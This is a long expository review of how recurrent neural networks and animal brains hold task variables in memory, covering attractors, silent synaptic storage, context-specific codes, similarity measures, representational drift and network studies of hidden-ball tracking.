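How a network learns may influence which form it uses. In *Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning*, Kononov, Pospelov and colleagues (2025) trained networks to judge one of two noisy signals while ignoring the other. Networks trained by reward often developed quasi-periodic attractors, especially for ambiguous signals, while networks trained on the correct answers developed almost only fixed points. But the researchers looked for these attractors while the signals stayed on, so the oscillations are not direct evidence of how a network keeps a value during a delay. The reward-trained networks held their final choice at one of two stable fixed points.

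### Storage in the connections

Activity can also disappear during a delay without erasing the memory. In the brain, a burst of activity can strengthen or weaken a neuron's outgoing connections for seconds. Suppose a block on the left activates unit A, which strengthens A's connection to the output from 0.5 to 0.8, while unit B's stays at 0.5. Both units then fall silent, so a probe of their activity cannot detect where the block was. When a later signal turns both fully on, A sends 0.8 and B sends 0.5, which shows that the block was on the left. The counting argument still holds if the network's state includes its connection strengths.

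*Circuit mechanisms for the maintenance and manipulation of information in working memory* (Masse, Yang and colleagues, 2019) describes networks that could do this. Each had 100 recurrent units and was trained with a penalty on high activity. In the simplest task, the input represented dots moving in one of eight directions for half a second. After a one-second delay, a second set of dots appeared, and the network had to indicate whether they moved in the same direction as the first.

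The researchers trained 20 networks and tried to decode the first direction every 10 milliseconds, both from the units' activity and from the temporary connection strengths. Decoding from the connection strengths was perfect throughout the delay, but accuracy from activity fell below 40 per cent by the end of the delay in every network and was close to chance (one in eight) in 15 of them.

To find out whether the networks relied on activity or connection strengths for memory, Masse and colleagues swapped one or the other between trials just before the second set of dots appeared. The swapped values all came from real trials, unlike zeros. In 14 of the 15 networks with silent storage, swapping the activity had no significant effect, while swapping the strengths reduced performance to about chance.

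Silent storage worked only for short delays. Some networks still used it when the delay was 1.5 or 2 seconds, but none did at 2.5 seconds. When the connections recovered faster, no network used it even with a one-second delay.

Activity became more informative when the task required the networks to transform what they had seen. When the second direction had to be 90 degrees clockwise from the first, all 20 networks relied on both activity and connection strengths. The networks had built the rotation into their input connections instead of performing it through delay activity, so the stored code was already skewed by 90 degrees when the delay began. To prevent this early rotation, the researchers then announced only during the delay whether the network should look for the same direction or a rotated one. In this version, none of the 20 networks stored the direction silently.

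In another task, a network received one direction and then three test directions, and had to identify which test matched the first direction. A wrong test direction could appear twice in a row, so the network had to distinguish a repeated test from a match. It learned to store the first direction and the tests in different formats. On a scale where 1 means identical formats, the similarity was 0.23, compared with 0.92 when wrong directions never repeated. Silencing one group of inhibitory units for 200 milliseconds before the first test raised the similarity to 0.52 and reduced accuracy more than silencing any of the other three groups did. This is causal evidence that the activity of these units helped to change the format.

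Across tasks, the more a network had to transform the remembered direction, the more accurately that direction could be read from its activity at the end of the delay (a correlation of 0.79). Masse and colleagues conclude that temporary connection changes cannot support manipulation without persistent activity. That conclusion is too strong, because the experiments tested only one model of connection changes and one training method. In one of the 20 networks that had to handle repeated tests, the first direction did become unreadable from activity during at least one delay.

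The researchers fitted a separate decoder at each moment, so a sequence or a rotating pattern would also have counted as "persistent activity." Their result shows that information stayed in the activity, but not whether it stayed in the same form.

A network can also move a memory between its connection strengths and its activity. In another experiment by Masse and colleagues, networks had to remember two directions, and a cue indicated which one they would need next. The connection strengths held both directions almost perfectly, but activity carried more information about the cued one. If a second cue then selected the other direction, that direction became easier to read from activity again.

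*Activity Regeneration from Silent States in Neuronal Networks with Transient Synaptic Memory* (2026) also describes the two kinds of storage as complementary. *A single inference process underlies the behavior and neural circuits of working memory* (2026) proposes a model that combines them, in which activity represents the expected strength of a memory and a rapidly updated state represents the uncertainty. However, Kozachkov, Tauber and colleagues (2022), in *Robust and brain-like working memory through short-term synaptic plasticity*, found that networks with and without temporary connection changes could both keep a memory despite distractions, so these changes are not essential.

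### Penalising the usual solution

Ordinary training finds steady storage so often that it can look compulsory. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, tested this by penalising networks for resembling the usual solution. They first trained a reference network in the normal way. They then trained a second network on the same task, with an extra term in the quantity that training minimises:

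total loss = task error + λS

S measures how well a weighted sum of the new network's outputs can predict the reference network's activity, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Before calculating S, the researchers removed the part of each network's activity that directly drives its answer, because that part must be similar in two networks that give the same answers. A third network had to differ from both earlier networks.

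The result of comparing two networks can depend on which one is used to predict the other. Suppose a new network contains a copy of the reference network's solution, but adds so much irrelevant activity that the copy makes up only 1 per cent of the total. The reference network could then predict only about 1 per cent of the new network's activity, and the two would seem very different. Predicting the reference network's activity from the new network's would reveal the copy, because the new network's activity still contains all the information needed for that prediction.

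In one task, a cue indicated which of two noisy signals the network had to add up. All 40 normally trained networks, which started from four different scales of initial weights, stored the running total as a position along a line of approximate fixed points, with a separate line for each cue. The penalised networks oscillated instead, and did not use their fixed points, which were unstable, to store the total.

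In the reference network, a linear readout consistently recovered the strengths of both signals. In the first penalised network, it recovered the strength of the relevant signal fairly well but often got the irrelevant one wrong. Even the cue, which stayed on throughout the trial, was hard to read linearly, and only a nonlinear decoder identified it about as accurately as in the normal networks. A researcher using only a linear probe might have concluded that the network had largely lost track of which signal was relevant, even though it was doing the task.

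Another task required a three-bit memory. Three input channels each delivered occasional upward or downward pulses, and the network had to keep reporting the direction of the latest pulse on each channel. Normal networks store the eight possible combinations at stable fixed points arranged like the corners of a cube. Between these are saddle points, which attract activity along some directions and repel it along others. The first penalised network had no fixed point that stabilised any of the eight states, and its activity oscillated around unstable points. The second had a fixed point at each corner, but none of them was stable. Both penalised networks did the task with slight imperfections.

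This result shows that a network can hold a discrete memory without fixed-point attractors. It doesn't show that a network can hold one without a steady code, because the task required the network to report all three bits continuously, and its own fixed output readout recovered them at every step. The activity could also be stable while changing, since an attractor can be a cycle.

The remaining task is more informative about the code. A network received an angle, held it for a variable time and reported it only when a signal disappeared, so it did not have to output the angle during the delay. Normal networks held the angle on a ring of fixed points, and the direction in activity space that encoded it stayed fixed. In the first penalised network, that direction rotated, much as in the two-unit example. The network still reported the angle after an unpredictable delay, so its state must also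 have carried information about how far the code had rotated.

The alternative solutions sometimes worked better than the normal one. Normal networks usually did better under the conditions they had trained on, but the first penalised network was clearly better at remembering angles when both the noise and the memory load were high, though clearly worse when the load was low. In the task of adding up signals, the second penalised network did somewhat better than normal networks under heavy noise.

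This evidence comes from only two networks for each of three small tasks, and producing them took a deliberate penalty. But one working counterexample is enough to refute a claim of necessity. Ordinary training evidently favours stable fixed points in these tasks, but the tasks don't require them. Qian and Pehlevan suggest that a network trained on many tasks might have less freedom to find alternatives.

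### Keeping a place on a track

The usual form does appear in networks trained by reward to act in a simple world. In Hawes and Nolan's main task, an agent moves along a track 200 units long and earns a reward for stopping between positions 95 and 105. At each step it chooses to stop or go, and if it goes, it moves at a random speed. It receives its speed as an input but not its position. On half the trials a cue marks the reward zone, and on the others the agent has to work out its position by adding up its past speeds. Trained agents still stopped in the right place when the researchers halved or doubled the speeds, so they were not just counting steps.

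The main agent had 512 recurrent units. The researchers summarised their activity using its principal components, the directions along which it varied most. Plotted on the first two components, the activity traced a loop that corresponded to position on the track. While the agent moved, the network had a single attractor slightly ahead of the current position on this loop, which drew the activity forwards. When the agent stopped before the reward zone, an approximate line of stable states replaced the attractor, so the activity stayed where it was and continued to represent the agent's position.

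This ability depended on training that included stops. The researchers trained another network on a version of the task in which speed was never zero. When they later gave it a speed of zero, its activity drifted off the loop and it lost track of its location. It had learned to update its position but not to maintain it, because its training had never required that.

Hawes and Nolan then tested whether the agent used the position they had inferred. At each step they replaced the values of the first two components with chosen values, converted the result back into the activity of all 512 units, and let the network continue. The agent never stopped on the track when the values corresponded to places far from the reward zone, but stopped all along it when they corresponded to the zone or a point just before it. When the values indicated a distant place, the agent failed to stop even when the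 cue marked the zone.

This is stronger evidence than a drop in performance, because the agent's behavior would have been correct if it had been at the false position. It doesn't directly test the line of stable states, though. An experimenter could test that by shifting the activity along the line while the agent was standing still, then stop controlling the activity and check whether the agent later stopped too early or too late by the corresponding distance.

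The network also needed more than the position on the loop to perform well. With only the first four components, it could track its location, but it needed 15 to earn more than 99 per cent of the rewards, and more than 35 at unfamiliar speeds. The sixth component accounted for 4.1 per cent of the variation in activity. Fixing it at zero hardly affected how well a decoder could read the location, but reduced rewards on trials without a cue by 93 per cent.

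The result was similar for the connections. Hawes and Nolan split the table of connection weights into 512 simple patterns, ordered by strength. The two strongest largely produced the loop, and the five strongest were enough to earn over 75 per cent of the rewards at familiar speeds, but the network needed at least 224 to exceed 99 per cent. A sudden change in speed made the position estimate wrong for one step, and the full network corrected it on the next. With only the two strongest patterns, the error remained. The network held its position in a simple form but relied on hundreds of weak patterns to keep it accurate.

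## Different units in different contexts, the same patterns within one

Hawes and Nolan's agent tracked its position with the same loop of activity whether or not a cue marked the reward zone. Most individual units responded to a mixture of location and speed, and those that contributed most to the loop typically ramped up or down as the agent approached the reward zone. The agent had to stop in the same place with or without the cue, so it didn't need a separate code for each context. Separate codes are more useful when a change of context reverses the correct action.

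### Six units and two rules

Suppose a ball stops out of sight at the left, middle or right of a screen, equally often. In context A, the paddle has to go to the ball's position. In context B, it has to go to the mirror position, so that left and right swap and the middle stays the same. The network has six units that are each on (1) or off (0). In context A, units 1, 2 and 3 stand for left, middle and right, and the other three stay off. In context B, units 4, 5 and 6 take over and the first three stay off. With left as −1, middle as 0 and right as 1, the paddle goes to

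m = −x₁ + x₃ + x₄ − x₆

where x₁ is the output of unit 1, and so on.

A probe fitted in one context fails in the other, but a pooled probe, fitted to both, succeeds, as with the network that switched between units 7 and 12. Here the probe fitted in context A learns −x₁ + x₃, which is zero throughout context B, and the pooled probe learns −x₁ + x₃ − x₄ + x₆. The table gives their scores and the effect of silencing each group of units.

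| Test | Context A | Context B |
|---|---|---|
| Probe fitted in A (R²) | 1 | 0 |
| Probe fitted in B (R²) | 0 | 1 |
| Probe fitted to both (R²) | 1 | 1 |
| Correct moves with units 1–3 silenced | 33% | 100% |
| Correct moves with units 4–6 silenced | 100% | 33% |

If an experimenter mixed the two contexts, a probe would decode the position perfectly, and silencing either group of units would reduce accuracy from 100 to 67 per cent. A network in which all six units helped to encode the position in both contexts could give the same results.

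Encoding the ball with different units in each context helps the network move the paddle differently under the two rules, because the paddle's position is a fixed weighted sum of the units' outputs. If units 1 to 3 encoded the ball in both contexts and nothing else changed, the paddle would go to the same place under both rules. The network could still share those three units, but it would then need others that combine the ball's position with the rule.

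A transferred probe can also score far below zero. If the positions are numbered 1, 2 and 3 and the probe has no constant term, it predicts 0 throughout context B and gets an R² of −6. This is no worse a failure than an R² of 0, since in both cases the probe's predictions do not change with the ball's position.

*Before We Adapt* (2026) applies this kind of test to TD-MPC, an agent that learns an internal code and uses it to predict what will happen next. The experimenters fitted one probe for the agent's direction and another for its position, using all the states from one room, then tested both in unseen contexts without refitting. They conclude that such agents need codes that are less sensitive to physical changes that don't matter for the prediction.

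### Measuring overlap and similarity

To measure unit overlap, an experimenter can list the k most active units in each context and divide the number of units that appear on both lists by k. In the six-unit network, with k = 3, the overlap is 0. Two random sets of three units would share 1.5 units on average, an overlap of 0.5. For N units the chance level is k/N, so an overlap is hard to interpret without knowing N.

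Another measure uses the variance V of a unit's output across the stimuli in each context:

(V_A − V_B) / (V_A + V_B)

The measure is 1 for a unit that distinguishes stimuli only in context A, −1 for one that does so only in context B, and 0 for one that varies equally in both. It doesn't depend on which stimuli the unit responds to, so a unit that was on for "left" in one context and for "right" in the other would score 0, the same as a unit that was on for "left" in both.

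Both measures use only activity, whereas recruitment also requires an effect. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a unit in a language model that is active for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The questions are unrelated, but the unit pushes the model towards the word "John" in both cases. Shone and Dunlap found that a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled. A unit that seems to change roles between contexts may therefore have the same effect in each.

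Pattern similarity compares whole lists of outputs, usually by correlation. In the six-unit network, the pattern for "left" correlates perfectly with itself on every trial in context A. Its correlation with the pattern for "left" in context B is −0.2, the same as with the pattern for "right" in context A. For a code to be shared across contexts, the same position in two contexts should produce more similar patterns than two different positions do. A raw correlation between contexts doesn't establish this, because if some units are always highly active, every pattern will resemble every other.

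Patterns can change between contexts while the relations among them stay the same. In both contexts the patterns for left, middle and right are equally far apart, so a measure that compares only these distances gives a perfect similarity score, even though no probe fitted in one context works in the other. *Before We Adapt* uses both probes and a measure of this type, and the two can give conflicting results.

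Whether the same units are active in both contexts also depends on how a network spreads its activity over them. We can replace units 1 and 4 with one unit that outputs x₁ + x₄ and another that outputs x₁ − x₄, and do the same with the other two pairs. For a ball on the left, the first new pair outputs 1 and 1 in context A, and 1 and −1 in context B. Every unit now responds equally strongly in both contexts, but the network holds the same information and can make the same moves. A probe fitted in context A still fails in context B, because activity in the two contexts lies in different subspaces.

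Ablation gives a different result in the new arrangement because the paddle now depends only on the difference units. Silencing them disrupts both contexts, while silencing the sum units has no effect. In both contexts, the sum units encode the ball's position and the difference units encode the required move. The position and the required move are the same in context A, so a probe fitted there can't distinguish them.

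Comparing activity at single moments can also miss a difference between contexts. Qian and Pehlevan trained a network to add up one of two signals and penalised it for resembling the usual solution. The shape of the path its activity followed distinguished the contexts much better than the region the activity occupied.

### One network, 20 tasks

In a 2019 experiment, neuroscientists trained recurrent networks of 256 units on 20 short tasks. In some tasks, the network had to point in the direction of a stimulus, sometimes after a delay. In others, it had to point the opposite way, choose the stronger of two stimuli, or report whether two stimuli matched. One input unit indicated the current task throughout each trial.

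The experimenters measured how much each unit's output varied across the stimuli of each task, then grouped units with similar profiles. An example network had about 15 clusters. One was specialised for tasks that required pointing the opposite way. Another was active in decisions between two stimuli, whether they were shown together or the network had to remember the first. The clusters therefore corresponded more to processes shared by several tasks than to single tasks.

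Two of the tasks differed only in context. Each stimulus had a strength in each of two channels, and the network had to compare the stimuli by the first channel in one context and by the second channel in the other. Most units fell into three groups. With the first group silenced, the network failed in the first context but performed normally on the other decision tasks. With the second group silenced, it failed in the second context instead. Silencing the third group impaired every decision task.

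This resulted from how the network was connected. The input that signalled the second context strongly inhibited the first group, and the input that signalled the first context inhibited the second group. Each of these groups excited itself, inhibited the other and fed into the third. The network therefore used different units in different contexts to select the relevant channel, but the same units in both contexts to make the decision.

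Clusters were not necessary for good performance. The experimenters trained 256 networks with different settings and examined those that scored at least 90 per cent on every task. The best predictor of clustering was the function that turns a unit's total input into its output. Over 80 per cent of the networks that used either of two functions with no upper limit had more than five clusters. About 80 per cent of those that used functions that level off had only two, the fewest the clustering method allowed. The unlimited functions also bottom out at zero, which makes it easy to switch a unit off. One of the functions that level off does too, but networks that used it seldom formed clusters, so this property alone does not explain the difference, and the experimenters had no explanation for it.

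Training order also affected whether the same units handled both contexts. Networks trained on all the tasks at once had distinct groups of units for the two contexts. When the networks learned the tasks one after another, with a training method that protected connections important for earlier tasks, most units took part in both contexts about equally. Recordings from the frontal eye field of monkeys doing a similar pair of tasks looked more like those from the networks trained one task at a time.

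### The same dynamics in several tasks

*Structured flexibility in recurrent neural networks via neuromodulation* uses two tasks that require the same memory but different responses. The network receives an angle, the angle disappears, and the network later has to output either that angle or the opposite one. It could keep a separate memory for each task, or use one memory for both and change only how it turns the stored angle into a response.

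*Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo, 2024) found networks of the economical type. A dynamical motif is a recurring pattern of activity that performs one computation, such as holding a value or making a choice. The networks reused the same ring of attractors across tasks that required remembering a direction. *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* explains that the inputs in these tasks stay constant within each phase of a trial, so researchers can find the fixed points for each phase and compare them across tasks.

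The networks trained on 20 tasks give behavioural evidence for the same sort of reuse. A network was given the input for "point the opposite way", plus the input for "point after a delay", minus the input for "point now". It pointed the opposite way after a delay, although it had never received that combination of inputs before. Other combinations failed, and the method did not work for tasks that required matching two stimuli, so the networks had learned some reusable parts but couldn't combine them freely.

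When contexts share a memory motif, the code for the remembered variable stays the same across them, and only the steps before and after the motif need to differ. This is the opposite of the six-unit network. However, these networks received an input identifying the task throughout every trial, so they never had to remember the context itself. *Separating the what and how of compositional computation to enable reuse* (2025) addresses the harder case, where a network must infer the context and reuse computations while it learns tasks one after another.

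### Inputs and gates

*Modular representations emerge in neural networks trained to perform context-dependent tasks* (Johnston and Fusi, 2024) studies when separate groups of units form. The networks had no recurrent connections. Each input specified one of two contexts and seven yes/no features of a stimulus, only three of which mattered. The network had to make one or more yes/no decisions about the stimulus, and the correct rule for each depended on the context.

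The answers came from weighted sums of the units in the middle layer. As in the six-unit network, a weighted sum cannot apply conflicting rules to a code that keeps the stimulus and the context separate, so the middle layer has to mix them. Johnston and Fusi distinguish three ways to do this. In explicit modularity, different units are active in each context. In implicit modularity, activity in each context has its own subspace, but the same units can be active in both contexts, as when we replaced pairs of units with their sums and differences. An unstructured code has neither kind of division and mixes the features in many combinations.

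Separate groups of units, implicit modules and unstructured codes can all solve the task. The networks mainly developed separate groups when the input was low-dimensional, with each feature on its own dimension. When the input already mixed the features, for example with one unit for green squares and another for red circles, they developed implicit modules or unstructured codes, depending on how many decisions they had to learn. This is probably because a mixed input already provides most of the feature combinations required for the answers, so the networks have less to learn.

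Modular codes sped up learning in new contexts related to the old ones, while unstructured codes sped up learning in unrelated contexts. Separate codes can also make it harder to generalise from one context to another.

To tell whether a brain area whose neurons receive mixed features uses one code for two contexts, neuroscientists would have to compare subspaces. If they looked only for context-specific neurons, they might find none and conclude that the area uses one code, even if each context had its own subspace. *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks* (Flesch, Juechems and colleagues, 2022) reports codes of this kind, with a separate set of directions for each task, in both brains and artificial networks.

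A network's design also affects how it holds objects in memory. In *Geometry of naturalistic object representations in recurrent neural network models*, Lei, Ito and Bashivan (2024) trained recurrent networks on N-back tasks, in which the network has to report whether the current object matches the one it saw a set number of steps earlier. Plain recurrent networks largely used the same subspaces to hold an object's properties in every task. In GRUs and LSTMs, which have gates that control what they store, these subspaces were mostly specific to each task.

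Hintze and colleagues found nearly the reverse within a trial, where GRUs and LSTMs kept information in the same units and plain networks often did not. The tasks differed, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a design that helps keep information in the same units over time may not do so across contexts. This may be because gates make it easy both to hold a value steady and to store it elsewhere when the task changes.

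### Three levels of reuse

A network can also use nearly identical activity for two different behaviours. Candadai and Izquierdo (2018), in *Multifunctionality in embodied agents*, evolved simulated agents to do two tasks. In one, an agent caught falling circles and avoided falling lines. In the other, it moved left and right to balance a pole attached to its centre. In both tasks it saw objects through the same seven narrow rays, which fanned out in front of it, and used the same two motor units. Its input included no label for the task, and its connections did not change.

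Each task alone required at least two units between the sensors and the motors. Agents evolved to balance the pole did no better than random agents at catching circles, and agents evolved to catch circles balanced the pole only slightly better than random ones. The best agent evolved for both tasks scored 95.8 per cent on catching and avoiding and 95.4 per cent on balancing. It also had just two units between the sensors and the motors, so it could not have had a separate group of units for each task.

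Candadai and Izquierdo looked for reuse at three levels. The first is the circuit of units and connections, which this agent reused completely. The second is the set of attractors the network settles into when an experimenter holds its input fixed. The network had a single fixed-point attractor for every input they tested. Some of these attractors were in the same place in both tasks, and others were unique to one task.

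The third level is the network's activity while the agent is behaving. Because the input keeps changing, the network may never reach an attractor. For part of each task, the activity of the middle units was almost exactly the same whether the agent was catching a circle or balancing a pole. The total inputs to those units and the outputs of the motor units also matched. But the agent was keeping the circle near the first ray and the pole near the third.

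The difference came from what the agent had done earlier. At the start, its activity differed between the two tasks, and its movements brought the circle to one ray and the pole to another. After that, the same small corrections kept either object in place. This is consistent with the counting argument because the same motor commands were right in both tasks. The agent's position relative to the object took the place of a memory of which task it was doing.

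A probe for the object's direction, fitted while the agent tracked a circle, would therefore identify the wrong ray while the agent balanced the pole. A probe for the object's distance from the ray where the agent was trying to keep it might work in both tasks. Whether the activity means the same thing in both tasks depends on which variable we choose, and the activity alone doesn't determine that choice. This is a single agent, picked as the best of its kind, so it shows that such reuse is possible but not how common it is.

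Candadai and Izquierdo did not disturb the units to test which ones each behaviour relied on. *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (2025) combines a readout, disturbance and dynamical analysis in an agent that learned to navigate thousands of 10-by-10 mazes. The agent could see only a 3-by-3 patch at a time and kept its internal state when the goal was reset, so remembering the maze could help it. The analysis matched directions in the agent's activity to patterns in its behaviour. The ten best matches each had a correlation above 0.8, and disturbing those directions doubled the length of the agent's paths. An experimenter could test whether the agent used the same directions in every maze by identifying them in one set of mazes and disturbing them in another.

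### Mice that switch rules

Brains may also recruit different neurons in different contexts. *Joint sparse coding and temporal dynamics support context reconfiguration* (Shi, Che and colleagues, 2026) analysed recordings from the mouse medial prefrontal cortex, a region involved in switching between rules. The mice saw striped patterns and had to respond to some and not to others. Under one rule the right response depended on how closely spaced the stripes were, and under the other on their angle. The researchers used only patterns that called for the same response under both rules, to rule out differences due to movement.

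The 100 neurons with the highest average activity under each rule had an overlap of 0.32, compared with 0.61 in shuffled data. Many neurons that were highly active under one rule were much less active under the other. A linear decoder identified the rule from the activity of selected neurons about 83 per cent of the time. It was more accurate with a continuous stretch of activity than with the same number of scattered moments, and with moments in their true order than in shuffled order. The rule therefore affected how activity unfolded over time as well as which neurons were most active.

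Time may explain part of the low overlap. After each change of rule, the mice needed several sessions of retraining, so the recordings under the two rules came from different days. Neural activity can change over days even when an animal keeps doing the same thing. A control would compare two sets of sessions under one rule, separated by the same interval. If their overlap were also about 0.32, the change of rule would not explain the low overlap.

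Shi and colleagues compared ordinary artificial networks with spiking networks, whose units stay silent until their accumulated input crosses a threshold. When both types learned image classes in stages, the spiking networks had less overlap between the units used for different stages and forgot less. Adding thresholds to an ordinary network also reduced interference between contexts, while temporal dynamics helped only when combined with thresholds. The separation did not reduce transfer between similar tasks, although the ordinary networks often learned new stages faster.

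Rediff's *Unlocking Brain's Flexibility* (2026) describes another study of the prefrontal cortex, which found that the same clusters of neurons performed the same computation in different tasks, even though the stored information was sensory in one task and a planned action in another. The two findings are compatible because the most active neurons could change with the rule while a smaller group performed a common step, as in the networks trained on 20 tasks.

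### How much similarity needs no learning?

Two contexts can produce similar activity simply because their inputs are similar. *Random neural networks match observed dimensionality of neural population recordings* (Zhao, Pasek and Nemenman, 2026) calculates how much similarity to expect from an untrained network with random connections. It models each context as a constant input to every neuron, and gives the same network two inputs with a chosen degree of similarity.

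Averaged over time, the network's activity was about as similar in the two contexts as the inputs were. As the inputs got stronger, the similarity fell a little and then levelled off. If the inputs in two contexts have a similarity of 0.9, the average activity patterns should have a similarity somewhat below 0.9, even without training. High similarity between contexts is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned a shared code.

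The fluctuations around the average behaved differently. To compare them, Zhao and colleagues used

OS = Tr(Σ₁Σ₂) / √(Tr(Σ₁²) Tr(Σ₂²))

where Σ₁ and Σ₂ are tables of how the neurons' fluctuations vary together in each context, and Tr adds up the numbers on a table's diagonal. If activity fluctuates along a single direction in each context, OS is the squared cosine of the angle between the two directions. It is 1 if they are the same, 0.75 if they are 30 degrees apart, and 0 if they are at right angles.

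In the random network, OS fell steeply as the inputs became stronger. Even with an input similarity of about 0.95, the average patterns could stay alike while the fluctuations had substantially different directions. Finding that activity fluctuates in different subspaces in two contexts is therefore not enough to show that a network has learned a separate code for each, since random connections can also produce such a difference.

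Zhao and colleagues suggest OS as the more revealing measurement because it depends on how neurons interact, while the similarity of the averages depends mainly on the properties of single neurons. A departure from the random network's prediction would count as evidence of special structure. The number of dimensions in the activity is less useful because, in recordings from the motor areas of monkeys making reaching movements, it was about as low as in the random network, except over very short periods.

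The overlap of 0.32 in mice comes from comparing average activity, so by this argument it may largely reflect how different the inputs to the prefrontal cortex were under the two rules. Nobody measured those inputs. In an artificial network, the experimenter knows the inputs and can run an untrained copy on the same trials to get a direct baseline for both overlap and similarity. The random model is only a rough guide to trained networks, since it performs no task and its inputs never change within a context. It also cannot explain why silencing one group of units disrupted one context and spared another in the networks trained on 20 tasks, because that result depended on how training had arranged the connections.

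### Stability across further learning

Even if a network uses the same code across contexts, later learning may change it. Neuroscientists use the term "representational drift" for a gradual change in neural activity that leaves behaviour intact. In *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, Si and Qin (2026) studied this drift in recurrent networks of 256 units that learned 18 of the 20 tasks from the 2019 experiment, one after another.

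Networks trained only on the current task largely forgot the earlier ones. Other networks also trained on stored trials from earlier tasks, a method called replay, and their accuracy was at least 95 per cent for almost every task at almost every stage. After each new task, the researchers ran the same test trials from the first task and compared the network's activity with its activity on those trials at earlier stages. The table gives the average correlation between stages 17 tasks apart, the largest separation possible.

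| What was compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Each unit's average activity over a trial | about 0.63 |
| The activity of all units over the whole trial | 0.59 |
| The time course of each unit | about 0.43 |

The networks could still do the first task, but with a correlation of 0.59, the original activity predicted only about a third of the variation in the later activity. Units kept their overall level of activity better than their timing. Part of the organisation also survived, since activity remained more similar between matching phases of a trial than between different ones.

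These figures don't show how much of the code for a particular variable survived. A unit that is always highly active raises the correlation whatever the stimulus, which could make the code look more stable than it is. Changes in activity that have no effect on the response would make it look less stable. It would be more informative to fit a probe for the direction of the stimulus after the first task and test it after the last, or to apply the network's original output connections to its later activity. If those connections still produced the right response, the drift would have spared the activity that determines the response; if not, the connections must have changed along with the code.

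The result also depends on whether the comparison keeps track of which unit is which. *Evidence of an Emergent "Self" in Continual Robot Learning* (2026) compares robot controllers as they learn new behaviours, but first pairs the units of neighbouring networks so that their activity matches as closely as possible overall. If two units swapped roles during learning, Si and Qin's measures would register a change but the robot study's would not. The robot study used its measure to separate groups of units that persisted across behaviours from groups that changed with each one. Because the method looks for the best match, it will find some similarity even between unrelated units, so its scores need to be compared with those from networks that have nothing in common.

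Si and Qin also tested whether drift could be prevented without harming performance. They trained networks to classify images, with a penalty for any change in the activity that images from the first task produced. Stronger penalties reduced drift and left accuracy on the first task unchanged, but made the networks worse at learning new tasks. They point out that the penalty may have restricted learning in other ways, and that a better-designed one might interfere less. In these networks at least, keeping the old activity fixed did not help preserve the old skill, because replay preserved it without the penalty.

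## Networks trained with and without a tracked variable

Si and Qin penalised changes in a network's activity and measured what the network lost as a result. A similar experiment can test whether a network needs to hold a task variable at all. Researchers train some networks with pressure to hold the variable, train others without that pressure, and compare the results.

This design tests whether a task requires a variable more directly than probing or ablation, which examine a network that has already learned one solution. If networks without the variable perform as well as networks with it, the task does not require it.

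A drop in performance is harder to interpret when a network isn't trained to report the variable. Training a network to report a variable gives it extra feedback, which might improve its learning for reasons unrelated to the variable. A network may also learn to represent the variable without this training, so researchers have to check whether each network represents it.

### Following the hidden ball

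Rajalingham and colleagues used this design to test whether humans and monkeys follow the hidden ball in M-Pong or calculate directly where it will arrive. Twelve people played 200 combinations of starting position and velocity between them, and two monkeys played the same 200. The monkeys first learned the game with the ball in view, then played well from the first session with the panel. They had practised on only 50 of the combinations by then, but they did equally well on their first attempts at the other 150, so they had not simply memorised the answers.

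The average size of a player's errors reveals little about strategy. Suppose a person puts the paddle one unit too high for one ball and one unit too low for another, and a network does the reverse. Their errors have the same average size but opposite patterns. Rajalingham and colleagues therefore calculated each player's average signed error for each of the 200 combinations. The player's human-consistency score is the correlation between these errors and those of the humans, corrected for noise and for the ball's true final position. The monkeys scored 0.89. Comparing humans with other humans gave 0.95, roughly the highest score anyone could expect.

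The networks were LSTMs and GRUs, mostly with 10 or 20 units, that received the video without the paddle. All of them learned to put the paddle at the right height when the ball arrived. One group was trained only to do this. The other groups were also trained to report the ball's position, either only while it was visible or throughout the trial. Some of the networks that reported it throughout used separate sets of outputs for the visible and hidden phases. None of the networks were trained to imitate humans or monkeys.

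Networks with and without the extra goal learned the game, and some played about as well as the humans and monkeys. A network's skill explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in resemblance to humans. How accurately a linear probe could locate the hidden ball explained 36 per cent of that variation and 39 per cent of the variation in resemblance to monkeys. The researchers compared all the networks by probe accuracy because some of those trained only to intercept the ball might also have come to represent its position in a form the probe could read.

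Tracking a ball also tends to make a network's activity change slowly and smoothly, and this smoothness, rather than the tracking itself, could have caused the resemblance. To test this, Rajalingham and colleagues trained more networks only to intercept the ball, with a penalty for fast or jerky activity. These networks resembled humans more than those without the penalty did, but less than networks trained to track the ball with separate outputs for the two phases.

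The humans and monkeys made larger errors when the ball moved further up or down behind the panel, as they would if their estimates were pulled towards where they last saw it. The most human-like networks made the same kind of error. The networks could not have copied it from the humans or monkeys, so it probably came from learning how balls usually move in the game.

The networks trained to track also developed a more readable code for the ball's velocity, although they were not trained to report it. A network needs the velocity to update the ball's position behind the panel. Across all the networks, those with a more readable velocity during the hidden phase played better (a correlation of 0.57). This hints that such a code is helpful, although better training might have improved both the code and the play.

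A network can play M-Pong without learning to report the ball's position, but learning to report it makes the network's errors more like an animal's. The result is weaker evidence that a network can play without tracking the ball in any form, because the linear probe could have missed a complicated code for the ball's position. A more flexible probe could have found the position even if the network never calculated it, by working it out from the ball's starting position, its velocity and the elapsed time.

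The most human-like design was an LSTM with separate outputs for the visible and hidden phases. Its training allowed it to encode the ball differently in each phase, so it didn't have to be forced to use one code throughout to resemble humans. In monkeys, the code seems to be similar in both phases, based on later recordings from their frontal cortex. This supports the idea that monkeys track the ball, though they may not need to.

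### Finding food and judging motion

A tracked variable seems more useful in ForageWorld, the simulated world in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*. An agent has to find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators in a 96-by-96 arena, of which it sees only the 9-by-11 patch around it. It earns the most reward by keeping its health, food, water and energy above half. The standard agent has 512 recurrent units and an additional goal, which is to predict its own position relative to where it started. Training minimises:

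total loss = loss for learning from reward + 0.025 × squared error in position

A linear probe could recover the standard agent's current position from its activity, as well as its positions 50 to 100 steps earlier or later. When the experimenters removed the additional goal, the probe did no better than chance. Performance fell in large arenas but not in small ones, and the agents moved in much the same way. Agents did worse still when the recurrent layer was replaced with one that had no memory, often getting stuck in small loops and dying much sooner.

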